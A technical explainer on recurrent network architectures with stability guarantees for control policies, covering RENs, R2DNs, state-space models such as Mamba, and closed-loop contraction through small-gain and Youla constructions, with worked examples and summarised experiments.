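RENs include all stable linear systems. With every neuron weight set to zero, the state update is h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B2·o(t), where A can be any matrix with a spectral radius below 1, whatever its norm. These systems include delay lines, so a policy that applies a feedforward network to a fixed window of observations is also a REN.

The class also includes the plain recurrent networks that Miller and Hardt obtain by clipping the norm of W. These have A = 0, D11 = 0, B1 = I and C1 = W. The same settings cover networks that contract only after rescaling individual coordinates, such as the tanh network whose matrix has a norm of 2.06. Earlier conditions for contracting echo state networks used the same rescaling, so random RENs come from a strictly larger set. With D11 = 0, the class reduces to the networks of the 2020 paper.

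Contracting GRUs and LSTMs are not special cases of RENs, because their gates multiply two signals that both depend on the hidden state, whereas a REN only adds signals and applies σ to the result. But a large enough REN can approximate them, since RENs can approximate any contracting system with a finite Lipschitz bound. *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees* (2025) uses RENs for flight control and cites both this flexibility and their ability to be trained with ordinary gradient descent.

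### Accuracy and sensitivity in experiments

Revay and colleagues tested RENs on two standard problems in system identification, the task of learning a model that predicts a physical system's output from its input. In the first, a shaker mounted on the wing of an F-16 fighter jet vibrates the aircraft, and the model predicts the readings of three accelerometers. The data come from seven experiments, four for training and three for testing, with 73,728 samples each. All models had about 118,000 parameters. The standard RNN had 340 neurons, the LSTM had 170, and the RENs had 150 neurons and a hidden state with 75 entries.

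They measured accuracy by the size of the prediction error relative to the size of the true output. To measure sensitivity, they used gradient ascent to search for two similar inputs with very different outputs, and recorded the largest ratio of output difference to input difference. The search can miss the worst case, so this ratio is a lower bound on the true Lipschitz constant. On the F-16 data, acyclic RENs with a tighter Lipschitz bound were less accurate.

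| Prescribed bound γ | Largest sensitivity found | Test error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 8.8 | 30.0% |
| 20 | 17.5 | 25.7% |
| 40 | 36.7 | 20.1% |
| 60 | 44.9 | 18.5% |
| 100 | 60.6 | 17.2% |
| None | 91.0 | 16.2% |

For bounds up to 40, the search found sensitivities of about 90% of the bound, so the guarantees are nearly tight. Reducing the bound from 100 to 40 lowers accuracy by about three percentage points, and reducing it from 40 to 10 lowers accuracy by another ten. Some of this loss is probably unavoidable, because the aircraft resonates strongly at certain frequencies and a model less sensitive than the aircraft cannot reproduce its response.

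RENs with loose bounds had slightly lower test errors than the LSTM and were typically about a tenth as sensitive as the standard RNN. Without a prescribed bound, the REN had an error of 16%, compared with 24% for the 2020 network. In a separate test, the researchers attacked several models with input perturbations of total size below 0.05. The outputs changed by 8.6 to 980 times the size of the perturbations, and the RNN and the LSTM were among the most sensitive models.

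The second problem was to predict the output voltage of a Wiener–Hammerstein system, which consists of a linear filter, a fixed nonlinearity and another linear filter. Large random disturbances acted inside the system when the training data were recorded, but not when the test data were. Each model had about 42,000 parameters. The RNN had 200 neurons, the LSTM had 100, and the RENs had 100 neurons and 40 hidden-state entries. RENs again gave the best trade-off between accuracy and robustness, and their sensitivity was typically about 1% of the RNN's.

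These results are good evidence that a model can have a guarantee without being less accurate than an LSTM. But both systems are stable and forget old inputs, so they suit a contracting model. The experiments also measured total sensitivity, not how quickly errors disappeared. And the models' outputs did not affect their later inputs the way a policy's actions do.

In an experiment closer to what a policy's memory has to do, Revay and colleagues trained a contracting REN to estimate the whole state of a simulated reaction that spreads along a line, given its boundary values and a single measurement at the midpoint. If the true state is one possible trajectory of the network, contraction makes every other trajectory converge to it. If the network's one-step prediction is wrong by up to ρ, the estimation error eventually stays below 2·K·ρ/(1 − α). The REN started from a wrong estimate and quickly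 converged to the true state, whereas a simulation of the reaction from the same estimate did not.

### Shrinking a trained network

A large REN may run too slowly on a robot's processor. *State dimension reduction of recurrent equilibrium networks with contraction and robustness preservation* (Shakib, 2025) shows how to reduce the hidden state's dimension after training while keeping the same guaranteed contraction rate and Lipschitz bound.

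The method represents the full hidden state h as V·ĥ, where ĥ is a shorter vector and V is a matrix with one column for each of its entries. One step of the original network usually leads to a state that V·ĥ cannot represent exactly. The reduced network therefore moves to the closest state that it can represent, measuring distance with the matrix P from the original contraction proof. The new hidden state is

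ĥ(t+1) = (Vᵀ·P·V)⁻¹·Vᵀ·P·h(t+1)

This keeps the guarantee because the original step shrinks the P-distance between two states by a factor of α, and moving both to their closest representable states cannot increase it. The argument works for every V with independent columns, even one that reduces the hidden state to a single number. It would fail for a projection based on ordinary distance, which can increase the P-distance.

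The choice of V therefore affects only accuracy. Shakib's algorithm repeatedly adjusts V to make the linear part of the small network respond like that of the large one. The algorithm may not converge, but every intermediate network keeps the guarantees.

Shakib tested the method on a randomly generated REN with 100 hidden-state entries, 100 neurons and a gain bound of 2. When reduced to 10 hidden-state entries, the network had an output error less than a tenth as large as the output. Across reduced sizes from 1 to 50, errors were typically a few percent, though they did not fall steadily as the size increased. All measured gains stayed below 2. A trained policy could be harder to compress than a random network, particularly if it stores many separate past observations.

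The method keeps every neuron. In this example, it would reduce a network with a full D11 from 40,000 internal weights to 12,100, of which 10,000 connect neurons to one another.

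## Larger models: recurrent deep networks and stable linear recurrences

A REN becomes slow as its number of neurons grows, even if its hidden state is small. In an acyclic REN, each neuron's output depends on the neurons before it, so 150 neurons take 150 sequential calculations per time step, or 150,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps. This leaves most of a graphics processor (GPU) idle, because a GPU gets its speed from doing many calculations at once. Training adds a second sequence of calculations, because the gradients pass back through the neurons one at a time.

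Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2025), in *R2DN*, remove the implicit layer. Their robust recurrent deep network (R2DN) sets D11 to zero and replaces the single layer of neurons with a whole feedforward network φ:

v(t) = C1·h(t) + D12·o(t) + b_v

w(t) = φ(v(t))

h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B1·w(t) + B2·o(t) + b_h

The network φ can have any number of layers, and a GPU evaluates all the neurons in a layer at once. If φ is an ordinary deep network, the R2DN is still a REN, but its D11 contains only the weights between neighbouring layers. There is no obvious way to impose that pattern, or the pattern of a convolution, in the REN formula. With k neurons, the number of weights inside the nonlinear part is proportional to k² in a REN and to k²/L in an R2DN with L layers, so a four-layer φ can have twice as many neurons as a REN with the same number of these weights.

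### A small-gain argument for contraction

φ only needs to be 1-Lipschitz, meaning that its outputs never differ by more than its inputs do. Several direct parameterizations of such networks already exist. The remaining step is to choose the linear part so that the whole loop contracts.

Suppose two copies receive the same observations, and let V again be the squared weighted distance between their hidden states. The weights of the linear part are chosen so that

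V(t+1) < V(t) + |Δw|² − |Δv|²

whenever the copies differ. Since φ is 1-Lipschitz, |Δw| is at most |Δv|, so V shrinks at every step. The matrix condition behind the inequality is strict, which makes V shrink by at least a fixed fraction. This is a version of the small-gain theorem from control theory: if the gains around a loop multiply to less than 1, a difference loses strength each time it goes round.

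The formula for the weights resembles the one for RENs. The builder computes XᵀX + ε·I, adds C1ᵀ·C1 to its top-left block and F·Fᵀ to its bottom-right block, and calls the result H. The matrices X, C1 and F are free, and so is Y in

E = ½·(H11 + H22 + Y − Yᵀ),  A = E⁻¹·H21,  B1 = E⁻¹·F

In an example with one hidden-state entry, XᵀX + ε·I has rows (1, 0.5) and (0.5, 1). With C1 = F = 1, both diagonal entries of H are 2, so E = 2, A = 0.25 and B1 = 0.5. The slope of φ lies between −1 and 1, so each step multiplies a difference in the hidden state by a factor between −0.25 and 0.75. Tripling C1 and F raises E to 10 and widens this range to between −0.85 and 0.95, so stronger connections through φ slow the forgetting but cannot prevent it.

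This formula guarantees only that the rate is below 1. Dividing H22 by α² in the expression for E, as in the later REN formula, guarantees a rate of α. In the first example, α = 0.5 gives E = 5 and a largest factor of 0.3.

Requiring a gain below 1 on each side of the loop is less restrictive than it may seem, because some stable networks that break this requirement can be rescaled to meet it. For example, if φ has a Lipschitz constant of 2 and the linear part has a gain of 0.4, halving the output of φ and doubling B1 satisfies both requirements and leaves the network unchanged. Barbara and colleagues point out that training adjusts both parts together, so it can make such rescalings itself.

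### R2DNs against RENs

Barbara and colleagues compared the two architectures, with similar numbers of parameters, on the F-16 data, the reaction–diffusion observer, and feedback control of a linear system. The epoch times below come from the first version of the paper, and the times per step come from its 2026 revision.

| Task | Training epoch, REN | Training epoch, R2DN | One time step, REN | One time step, R2DN | Test error of the R2DN |
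|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| F-16 vibrations | 85.0 s | 16.8 s | 283 µs | 12.6 µs | Slightly higher |
| Observer | 0.663 s | 0.565 s | 375 µs | 12.5 µs | Lower |
| Feedback control | 5.66 s | 0.564 s | 767 µs | 16.8 µs | Similar |

Training sped up least for the observer because it learned to predict one step ahead, so each epoch ran the network only a few times. R2DNs trained five to ten times as fast where an epoch contained long simulations. In a separate test on a scalar function, computation time also rose much more slowly for R2DNs as the networks became more accurate.

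For most policies, the faster training matters more than the faster inference. A controller that acts 50 times a second has 20,000 µs per step, so on the GPU in these tests even the REN was fast enough.

All of these networks were contracting, but none had a prescribed Lipschitz bound. The experiments therefore don't measure how much accuracy an R2DN loses under a tight bound, the setting in which RENs lost accuracy. An R2DN could lose more than a REN, because its formula for a prescribed bound sets D22 to zero. Observations can then reach the action within the same step only through φ, and Barbara and colleagues warn that this may limit what the network can represent.

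An R2DN with a large hidden state still has many parameters, since X has 4n² entries for n hidden-state entries. One way to reduce this number is to split the linear part into many small independent systems. In the extreme case, each system's state is a single number, and the number of parameters grows in proportion to n.

### Linear recurrences

State-space models take this splitting further. Each layer updates its hidden state by a linear rule, h(t+1) = A·h(t) + B·u(t), where u is the layer's input, and applies a nonlinear function only to the output. When A is diagonal, each entry of the hidden state evolves separately, with its own eigenvalue λ. The eigenvalues are usually complex numbers, so an entry rotates as it shrinks and can follow oscillations.

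Contraction takes one line to prove. Two copies that receive the same inputs differ by Δh(t+1) = A·Δh(t), so with a diagonal A, the contraction rate is the largest |λ| and there is no overshoot. The Linear Recurrent Unit, a widely used layer of this kind, computes

λ = exp(−exp(μ) + i·exp(θ))

from free numbers μ and θ. The size of λ is exp(−exp(μ)), which is below 1 for every μ. To guarantee a particular rate α, a builder can multiply every λ by α.

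An eigenvalue of size 0.999 keeps 37% of an input's effect after 1,000 steps and 0.005% after 10,000. A layer can combine such slow entries with fast ones, and each entry's eigenvalue determines how long its memory lasts. Training rarely finds slow eigenvalues without help, so it usually starts with eigenvalues close to 1 in size. *L2RU* (Massai, Zakwan and Ferrari-Trecate, 2025) tested this on linear systems with memory constants of up to about 200 steps. Starting near the right memory length improved accuracy, particularly for models with a dense A, which otherwise tended to learn responses that faded too quickly.

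Linear updates are also fast to train. Two successive steps, with factors λ₁ and λ₂ and inputs u₁ and u₂, combine into a single linear step with factor λ₂·λ₁ and input λ₂·u₁ + u₂. A GPU can therefore combine steps in pairs, then pairs of pairs, and process 1,024 steps in about ten rounds. This method is called the parallel scan. It doesn't work for a tanh network, because two tanh steps don't combine into a single tanh step.

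The drawback is that the hidden state never passes through a nonlinear function inside its own layer. Nonlinear behaviour has to come from the functions between layers, so these models usually have several layers.

### What happens when layers are stacked

A stack of contracting layers is contracting if the functions between them are Lipschitz, but it takes longer to forget a perturbed observation than any of its layers would alone, as in the multilayer LSTMs.

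Suppose that each layer computes h(t) = 0.9·h(t−1) + 0.1·u(t) and passes h(t) to the next. If a single input is too high by 1, the output of one layer is wrong by 0.1 at once and by less than 0.001 after 44 steps. With four layers, the output error at first is only 0.0001. It peaks at 0.024 about 26 steps later and takes 90 steps to fall below 0.001. The error k steps after the false input is

0.0001 · (k+1)(k+2)(k+3)/6 · 0.9^k

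No constant times 0.9^k bounds this expression for all k, so the stack does not have a contraction rate of 0.9 even though every layer does. It does have a rate of 0.95, with an output error of at most 0.158·0.95^k, which guarantees recovery after 99 steps. A builder who takes the rate from a deep model's eigenvalues should therefore add a margin or calculate the response of the whole stack.

Every layer in this example has an l2 gain of 1, and so does the stack. In general, the gains of successive layers multiply. Most state-space models also have skip connections, which add a layer's input to its output. If the linear part has a gain of γ and the nonlinear function has a Lipschitz constant of ζ, the layer's gain is at most γ·ζ + 1, so six layers with γ·ζ = 1 could amplify a perturbation 64 times.

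### State-space models with a prescribed gain

In the L2RU, Massai and colleagues keep the total gain within a prescribed bound by dividing the final output matrix by the product of the layer gains. Each layer's gain can then vary freely during training. They define the gain for a single input sequence, but the same product also bounds the incremental gain, which applies to the difference between two sequences and is the one that matters for a policy with perturbed observations. This holds because a linear system has the same gain for differences as for single inputs, and the nonlinear functions are Lipschitz.

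They give two direct parameterizations of the linear part. One produces a dense A and covers almost every linear system within the gain bound whose input, output and hidden state have the same size. The other keeps A diagonal but misses some systems that satisfy the bound. When trained to copy a linear system with a gain of 3, the dense version reached that gain once the bound was set somewhat above 3, while the diagonal version stayed well below 3 even with a bound of 12. In three-layer models of two connected water tanks, the dense version had a test error of 0.316, against 0.430 for the diagonal one, but took 83 seconds to train instead of 13.

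The diagonal version's speed may not carry over to training a policy. Massai and colleagues note that most of the time spent training a controller in simulation often goes to running the environment one step at a time. The parallel scan helps more when an algorithm first records episodes and then updates the weights from them.

Multiplying the layers' gains can greatly overstate the gain of the whole network. If one layer doubles the first entry of a signal and halves the second, and the next layer does the opposite, each has a gain of 2. The product is 4, but the two layers together leave the signal unchanged, so their combined gain is 1. Keeping the product below a prescribed bound would weaken both layers unnecessarily.

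*LipSSM* (Yoshino, Uchida and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this loss by letting each layer weight some directions more than others. Layer l has a matrix Q(l), and the weights ensure that its output difference, measured with Q(l), is no larger than its input difference, measured with Q(l−1). Chaining these inequalities bounds the gain of the whole network. The designer fixes only the first and last matrices, and the others are learned in training. In the example, the bound equals the correct gain of 1 when the matrix between the layers divides the first squared difference by 4 and multiplies the second by 4.

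Yoshino and colleagues set the sensitivity bound to 1 and searched for the weights and inputs that gave the highest sensitivity, using networks of up to eight layers. In every configuration, the highest sensitivity they found was between 0.996 and 1, so the bound is nearly tight for the most sensitive networks. They then trained a two-layer LipSSM to copy a tanh unit whose memory is multiplied by 0.9 at each step. Its normalized squared error was 0.003, compared with 0.43 for the best convolutional network with the same type of bound. The convolutional network uses only a short window of inputs. However, LipSSM took about 100 minutes to train, while the convolutional network took about 10.

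LipSSM guarantees a bound on the gain but no contraction rate. It builds each layer from a matrix M whose norm is at most 1, which keeps differences in the hidden state from growing but does not make them shrink at any particular rate. Multiplying the columns of M that act on the hidden state by a constant α between 0 and 1 makes each layer contract at rate α in its own weighted norm. The gain bound still holds because the norm of M stays at most 1.

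### When the input also sets the decay

Mamba, the best-known recent state-space model, changes its decay with every input. In its exact form, each entry of the hidden state follows

h(t) = e^(−λΔ(t)) · h(t−1) + (1 − e^(−λΔ(t))) · c(t)

Here λ is a positive trained constant, and the network computes both the timescale Δ(t) and the target c(t) from the current input. A large Δ overwrites the old state with the target, and a small Δ preserves the old state. What the model retains can therefore depend on the input, which fixed eigenvalues do not allow.

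Each step multiplies the difference between two copies with the same inputs by e^(−λΔ(t)), which is always below 1, but the difference may never disappear. If λ = 1 and Δ(t) takes the values 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, their sum never exceeds 1, so at least 37% of the difference remains forever. Mamba computes Δ as ln(1 + e^z), where z depends on the input. If z stayed at −20 with λ = 1, a difference would take about 340 million steps to halve.

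Recovery thus depends on what the policy observes after the perturbation. A single false reading with a large timescale can overwrite the hidden state, and true readings with small timescales will then preserve the error. To shrink the error to 1%, the later timescales have to add up to 4.6/λ, however many steps that takes.

If A isn't diagonal, stable eigenvalues guarantee even less. The two matrices from the REN example, one with rows (0.5, 2) and (0, 0) and the other with rows (0, 0) and (2, 0.5), both have eigenvalues of 0.5 and 0. But if the input makes the network alternate between them, a difference of 1 in the second coordinate becomes 2 in the first and then 4 in the second. In *A Control-Theoretic View of Mamba on Stability and Robustness*, Cao, Liu and colleagues (2026) give this kind of growth as a reason why input-dependent models need their own analysis. Mamba avoids it because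 its matrices are diagonal, and the paper proves that bounded inputs always give Mamba bounded outputs. As with GRUs, though, boundedness does not make two hidden states converge.

A perturbed input also changes the timescale, so the two copies decay at different speeds while the perturbation lasts. *Mamba State-Space Models Are Lyapunov-Stable Learners* (Halloran, Gulati and Roysdon, 2024) proves that small deviations do not grow exponentially. But the proof holds the input-dependent quantities at their unperturbed values, as Humphries and Midgley (2026) point out in *A Log-Timescale Perturbation Bound for Selective State Space Models*. Cao and colleagues let the timescale vary, but their bound grows in proportion to sequence length unless the timescale has a positive minimum.

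Humphries and Midgley prove a bound that holds at every length and needs no minimum, by measuring timescale errors as ratios. Suppose that the perturbed and true timescales always differ by a factor of at most e^ρ. The decay factors then differ by at most (e^ρ − 1)·(1 − e^(−λΔ)). The last factor is also the weight that the update gives to new input. When a small timescale slows forgetting, it therefore limits the new error in the same proportion. If the targets never exceed M in size and differ by at most η, two copies that start together stay within

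η + 2M·(e^ρ − 1)

of each other forever. With M = 1 and timescales that differ by up to 10%, the contribution from the timescales is 0.2. No bound that uses only these quantities can bring it below 0.095. The update in Mamba's released code satisfies a similar but looser bound if the timescale has an upper limit.

For a complete Mamba block, this approach still gives bounds that are far too loose to be useful. On two small models trained on stock-market order data, the certified sensitivity was at least 300,000 times the largest that gradient attacks found, mostly because the bound must hold for every possible input. A bound calculated along a particular input sequence was at most 12.7 times what the attacks found, but it does not cover other inputs.

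A builder who needs a guaranteed rate of forgetting can restrict the timescale Δ. Humphries and Midgley keep Δ between 0.001 and 0.1 in one of their two models. The smallest λ after training was 0.912, so even the slowest entry multiplies a difference by at most e^(−0.000912), or about 0.99909, per step. That entry needs up to 5,050 steps to reduce an error to 1% of its original size. In the other model, which uses Mamba's usual formula, the smallest timescale they could certify was about 10⁻²¹, which is too small to give a practical limit on how long an error lasts.

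Other methods provide evidence of stability but do not guarantee it. Zubić and Scaramuzza (2025), in *Regularity and Stability Properties of Selective SSMs with Discontinuous Gating*, add a penalty for violating a stability condition at sampled points. Across seven forecasting data sets, the penalty removed about 92% of the sampled violations and raised the prediction error by less than 0.018%, but the condition still does not hold everywhere. *Mamba Sequence Modeling meets Model Predictive Control* (2026) uses Mamba to predict the behavior of a system being controlled, and leaves the stability proof to future work.

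### Choosing among the architectures

| Architecture | Guarantee | Cost per step | Control over the rate | Training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Constrained GRU or LSTM | Incremental stability if the weights pass a test | A few matrix products | Indirect, through the test | Projection, or a penalty with regular checks |
| REN | Contraction and, if wanted, a gain bound | Neurons in sequence, or a solver | Prescribed | Unconstrained but slow |
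| R2DN | Contraction and, if wanted, a gain bound | One pass through a deep network | Prescribed after a small change to the formula | Unconstrained, up to ten times as fast as a REN |
| Diagonal linear layers | Contraction if the functions between layers are Lipschitz | One multiplication per state entry, plus the functions between layers | Exact for each layer, slower for the stack | Unconstrained, parallel over time |
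| L2RU | Contraction and a prescribed gain | As above, or a dense matrix product | Exact per layer only if A is diagonal | Unconstrained, parallel only if A is diagonal |
| LipSSM | A prescribed gain, with less waste across layers | Dense matrix products | None without a change to M | Unconstrained but slow |
| Mamba | No uniform rate unless the timescale has a minimum | Diagonal update, plus computing the timescale | Through the minimum timescale | Unconstrained, parallel over time |

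For a policy that learns by acting in a simulator, an R2DN is a sensible default because its guarantee covers the whole recurrent network and its speed doesn't depend on the parallel scan. Diagonal linear layers are more attractive when the training data are long recordings or when different sensors need different memory lengths. A REN still suits small networks, especially with a tight Lipschitz bound, where experiments have already measured the loss of accuracy. Mamba suits a policy that must retain inputs selectively, if the builder can accept slow recovery or a minimum timescale.

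None of these guarantees covers the environment's response to the policy's actions. Zakwan, Massai and colleagues (2026) stress in *Free Parametrization of L_2-Bounded Structured State-Space Controllers for Nonlinear Control* that a controller built from stable recurrent layers can still make the closed loop unstable.

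## Connecting the network to its environment

A wrong action leaves the environment in a different state, which changes the next observations and so the next actions. The closed loop of policy and environment can therefore amplify an error that the policy alone would forget.

Suppose the environment is a single number x, which the policy observes directly:

x(t+1) = 0.5·x(t) + a(t)

h(t+1) = 0.5·h(t) + x(t),  a(t) = k·h(t)

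The environment and the policy each forget quickly on their own. If two copies of the environment receive the same actions, the difference in x halves at every step. The difference in hidden state also halves when two copies of the policy receive the same observations. In the closed loop, differences eventually change by a factor of 0.5 + √k per step (for positive k). With k = 0.16 this factor is 0.9, so the loop forgets much more slowly than the environment or the policy alone. With k = 0.36 the factor is 1.1, so errors grow.

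### Trajectories that a tiny change redirects

Young and Pugeault (2024), in *Enhancing Robustness in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, measured this effect in policies trained with three reinforcement-learning algorithms, Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), TD3 and Dreamer V3, on seven simulated control tasks without noise. For each policy, they estimated the maximal Lyapunov exponent λ. A very small difference between two trajectories grows or shrinks like e^(λt) in the long run. When λ is negative, e^λ resembles a contraction rate, but it applies only to small differences near the measured trajectories.

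SAC and TD3 produced negative exponents on the three simplest tasks, moving a point mass and balancing or swinging up a pole on a cart. On the four tasks with a walking or running robot, SAC, TD3 and Dreamer V3 all produced positive exponents. Dreamer V3 had an exponent of 0.161 on Walker Walk. At that rate, a difference of 0.0001 grows to 1 in about 57 steps. In one SAC example, changing the robot's initial torso angle by 0.0005 degrees led to a visibly different trajectory after 50 steps and a significantly different total reward.

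The SAC and TD3 policies have no memory, so they forget every observation immediately, and better forgetting inside the network could not have prevented the divergence. The researchers perturbed the robot's state rather than an observation, but a false observation has the same effect one step later, because the wrong action leaves the robot in a slightly different state.

Young and Pugeault (*GIFT*, 2026) attribute the positive exponents to the reward functions. The reward for walking depends only on the torso's height, angle and speed, so training doesn't reward the policy for correcting differences in the other state variables. They record 128 episodes, take the one with the highest reward as a reference, and fine-tune the policy to follow it. For SAC on Humanoid Walk, this reduced the exponent from 0.192 to 0.0034 with no loss of reward, so small differences take about 200 steps to double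 instead of about four. But all twelve fine-tuned combinations of task and algorithm still had positive exponents, and one exponent rose.

An earlier remedy had a smaller effect. Young and Pugeault trained Dreamer V3 with a penalty on the spread among three predicted futures. The penalty lowered the exponent on Walker Stand from 0.169 to 0.065, but only the point-mass task became stable.

Some loops forget without special training, as most of those in *Unraveling the Hidden Dynamical Structure in Recurrent Neural Policies* did. To guarantee this in every case, a designer has to impose a condition on the loop.

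### The small-gain condition

The simplest condition uses only two numbers. Let γ be the policy's Lipschitz bound, and let μ be the corresponding gain of the environment from actions to observations. If an observation perturbation ε enters the loop, the total difference in what the policy receives is at most ‖ε‖ + μ·‖Δa‖, where Δa is the resulting difference in the actions. The policy multiplies this by at most γ, so

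‖Δa‖ ≤ γ·‖ε‖ + γ·μ·‖Δa‖

If γ·μ is below 1, collecting the terms in Δa gives

‖Δa‖ ≤ γ·‖ε‖ / (1 − γ·μ)

The small-gain argument behind R2DNs also applies to the policy and its environment. Barbara and colleagues show in *React to Surprises* that if the two satisfy the small-gain condition and each is contracting, the closed loop is contracting too.

In the opening example, the environment has a gain of 2 and the policy has a gain of 2k, so the condition requires k < 0.25, which is exactly the threshold at which the loop becomes unstable. With k = 0.16, the policy's gain is 0.32, but the closed-loop gain from a perturbation to the actions is 0.32/0.36, or about 0.89. Feedback makes the perturbation's total effect 2.8 times as large as it would be with a fixed observation stream.

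A REN or an R2DN can satisfy the condition by construction, since its designer can prescribe any γ below 1/μ. However, the condition ignores the direction in which the policy pushes. If k = −0.5, the policy pushes x back toward zero, and differences shrink by a factor of 0.87 per step even though γ·μ is 2. Most controllers are meant to push back like this, so the condition rejects many good ones. It also requires a finite μ, which rules out environments that are unstable on their own, such as an upright pendulum.

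Residual reinforcement learning is one way to handle an unstable environment. A conventional base controller stabilises the environment, and a network learns to add corrections to the controller's output. The network still receives the measurements directly, so it remains in a feedback loop with the stabilised environment, and its gain must stay small.

### A network that receives only prediction errors

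The Youla construction, which comes from linear control theory of the 1970s, changes what the network receives. Its three parts are:

- a base controller that already stabilises the environment;
- an observer, which is a model of the environment that runs alongside it, receives the same actions, and predicts each measurement;
- a contracting network, called the Youla parameter, whose input is the difference between the actual and the predicted measurement.

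The total action is the base controller's output plus the network's. Barbara and colleagues call the prediction errors "surprises". When the network is a REN, they call the policy a Youla-REN.

Consider an unstable environment, x(t+1) = 1.2·x(t) + a(t), with x as the measurement o. The observer keeps an estimate x̂ and corrects it with each measurement:

x̂(t+1) = 1.2·x̂(t) + a(t) + 0.7·(o(t) − x̂(t))

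The base controller contributes the action −0.7·x̂. Let e = x − x̂ be the observer's error. Subtracting the observer's equation from the environment's gives e(t+1) = 0.5·e(t) when the measurements are true. The action cancels because it enters both equations identically.

If a single measurement is too high by 1 and the observer was exact before, the prediction errors are 1, −0.7, −0.35, −0.175 and so on, whatever the network does. The effect of these shrinking errors dies out in both the network and the environment under the base controller. A network with a gain of 100 could cause a large excursion but could not make the loop unstable. If the network received the measurement itself instead of the prediction error, a gain of only 0.6 would be enough to multiply x by 1.1 at every step.

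### Where the closed loop stays contracting

The cancellation works for every linear environment with an accurate linear observer. Barbara and colleagues prove that, in this setting, any contracting network with a finite Lipschitz bound gives a closed loop that is also contracting and has a finite Lipschitz bound. They also prove the converse, that any controller achieving such a loop, even a nonlinear one, can be written in the Youla form with a suitable contracting network. The architecture therefore excludes none of these controllers.

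The same two results hold for nonlinear environments if the policy observes the full state exactly and the base controller alone makes the loop contracting. Knowing the exact state, the observer can predict the next state from the current state and action. Its prediction error is the disturbance that has just acted on the environment, which does not depend on the policy's actions.

The full-state theorem assumes exact sensors, so it doesn't bound the effect of false readings while they last. The loop is still guaranteed to recover afterwards. The last false reading corrupts one more prediction, but after that the prediction errors again equal the true disturbances, and contraction applies from whatever state the loop has reached.

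In a nonlinear environment with partial observations, the action no longer cancels out of the observer's error. The error changes by an amount that depends on the environment's state, which the actions influence, so the network is back in a feedback loop.

### A counterexample

Barbara and colleagues show how this can destroy contraction even when every part is contracting. Their environment is

x(t+1) = 0.5·|x(t)| + a(t) + w(t)

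where w is a disturbance that the policy does not know. The environment already forgets, so the base controller contributes nothing. The observer simulates the same equation without w, and the network has no memory:

x̂(t+1) = 0.5·|x̂(t)| + a(t),  a = min(2.5 − 5·(x − x̂), 0)

If w = 2 at every step, the system can rest at x = −13/9 and x̂ = −25/9. The prediction error there is 12/9, so the action is 2.5 − 60/9 = −25/6. The next x is 13/18 − 25/6 + 2 = −13/9, and the next x̂ is 25/18 − 25/6 = −25/9, so neither changes.

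If x and x̂ both start at zero, the loop never gets there.

| Step | x | x̂ | Prediction error | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 | −7.5 |
| 2 | −4.5 | −7.5 | 3 | −12.5 |
| 3 | −8.25 | −8.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 6.13 | 4.38 | 1.75 | −6.25 |
| 5 | −1.19 | −4.06 | 2.88 | −11.88 |
| 6 | −9.28 | −9.84 | 0.56 | −0.31 |

From here x settles into a cycle through about 6.3, −0.9 and −9.3. If the observer starts at −1 instead of 0, the loop goes to the resting point. Two copies of the loop with the same disturbance can therefore stay apart forever.

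A single false reading can also move the loop from the resting point to the cycle. Suppose the loop is at the resting point and one measurement is too low by 1. The prediction error appears to be 1/3, so the action is 0 instead of −25/6. The environment jumps to 2.72 and then approaches the cycle, where it stays even though every later measurement is correct. The closed loop is multistable, like Jaeger's unit, although its network has no hidden state.

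A better observer removes the problem in this case. The measurement is x itself, but the observer doesn't use it to update its estimate. If the observer instead predicts the next state as 0.5·|o| + a, the prediction error is always 2 and the action is always −7.5. The loop then contracts at a rate of 0.5 toward x = −11/3. This fix isn't available when the sensors don't reveal the full state.

### The weaker guarantee that remains

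The trajectories in the counterexample stay bounded, and Barbara and colleagues prove that this holds in general. The argument starts with the observer. Because ||x| − |x̂|| is at most |x − x̂|, the size of the error in the example obeys

|e(t+1)| ≤ 0.5·|e(t)| + 2

An error that starts at or below 4 therefore never exceeds 4, whatever actions the network outputs. The action then always lies between −17.5 and 0, so x eventually stays between −31 and 31.

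They call the general property d-tube contraction, where d stands for the unknown disturbances, including false measurements. Two copies of the loop that receive the same inputs satisfy

distance at time t ≤ K·α^t + c·(largest disturbance so far)

The first term decays, as in ordinary contraction. The second describes a tube within which the copies may stay apart. The tube's width is proportional to the disturbance, with a constant c that can be large if the network has a high gain.

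The guarantee therefore covers recovery only to tolerances wider than the tube. Some disturbance usually continues in a real environment, but if all disturbances stop after a false reading, time can be measured from that point, and the second term is zero from then on. The loop then converges exponentially, although K depends on the observers' errors as well as the initial distance between the copies.

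A builder can restore full contraction by applying the small-gain condition to the loop between the network and the prediction errors. In the counterexample, the environment and the observer each have a gain of 2 from the action, so the difference between them has a gain of at most 4. The loop is therefore guaranteed to contract if the network has a Lipschitz bound below 0.25, but the counterexample's network has a Lipschitz constant of 5. The loop also contracts if the disturbance w never exceeds 0.25 in size and the observer error starts at or below 0.5, because the error then stays at or below 0.5 and the network outputs zero.

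### Reinforcement-learning experiments

Barbara, Wang and Manchester (2023) ran the first experiments in *Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)*, simulating two nonlinear systems with noise. In one, an electromagnet holds a steel ball at a height of 5 cm, and the policy receives the ball's position and the coil current but not the ball's velocity. In the other, a motor swings a pendulum upright by turning the arm that carries it, and the policy receives two angles but not the angular velocities.

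The experiments compared Youla-RENs with an LSTM that received the measurements directly and added its output to the same base controller. Over six random seeds, both kinds of policy had a much lower control cost than the base controller, and the best ones matched nonlinear model predictive control, which uses a model to optimise the action online. The Youla-REN did better on the magnet, and the LSTM did slightly better on the pendulum. Networks trained without a base controller took many more epochs and still ended up worse than the base controller alone.

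The researchers then attacked the measurements with perturbations chosen by gradient descent over ten-step windows. They recorded how large an attack had to be to shift the ball by an average of more than 1 cm or the pendulum by more than 30 degrees. On the pendulum, the base controller and the LSTM were highly sensitive. Youla-RENs with a tighter Lipschitz bound generally withstood larger attacks but performed worse without attacks. The tightest bound shown for the pendulum, 25, made the policy less robust again, so a builder has to tune the bound on the closed loop rather than choose the smallest one.

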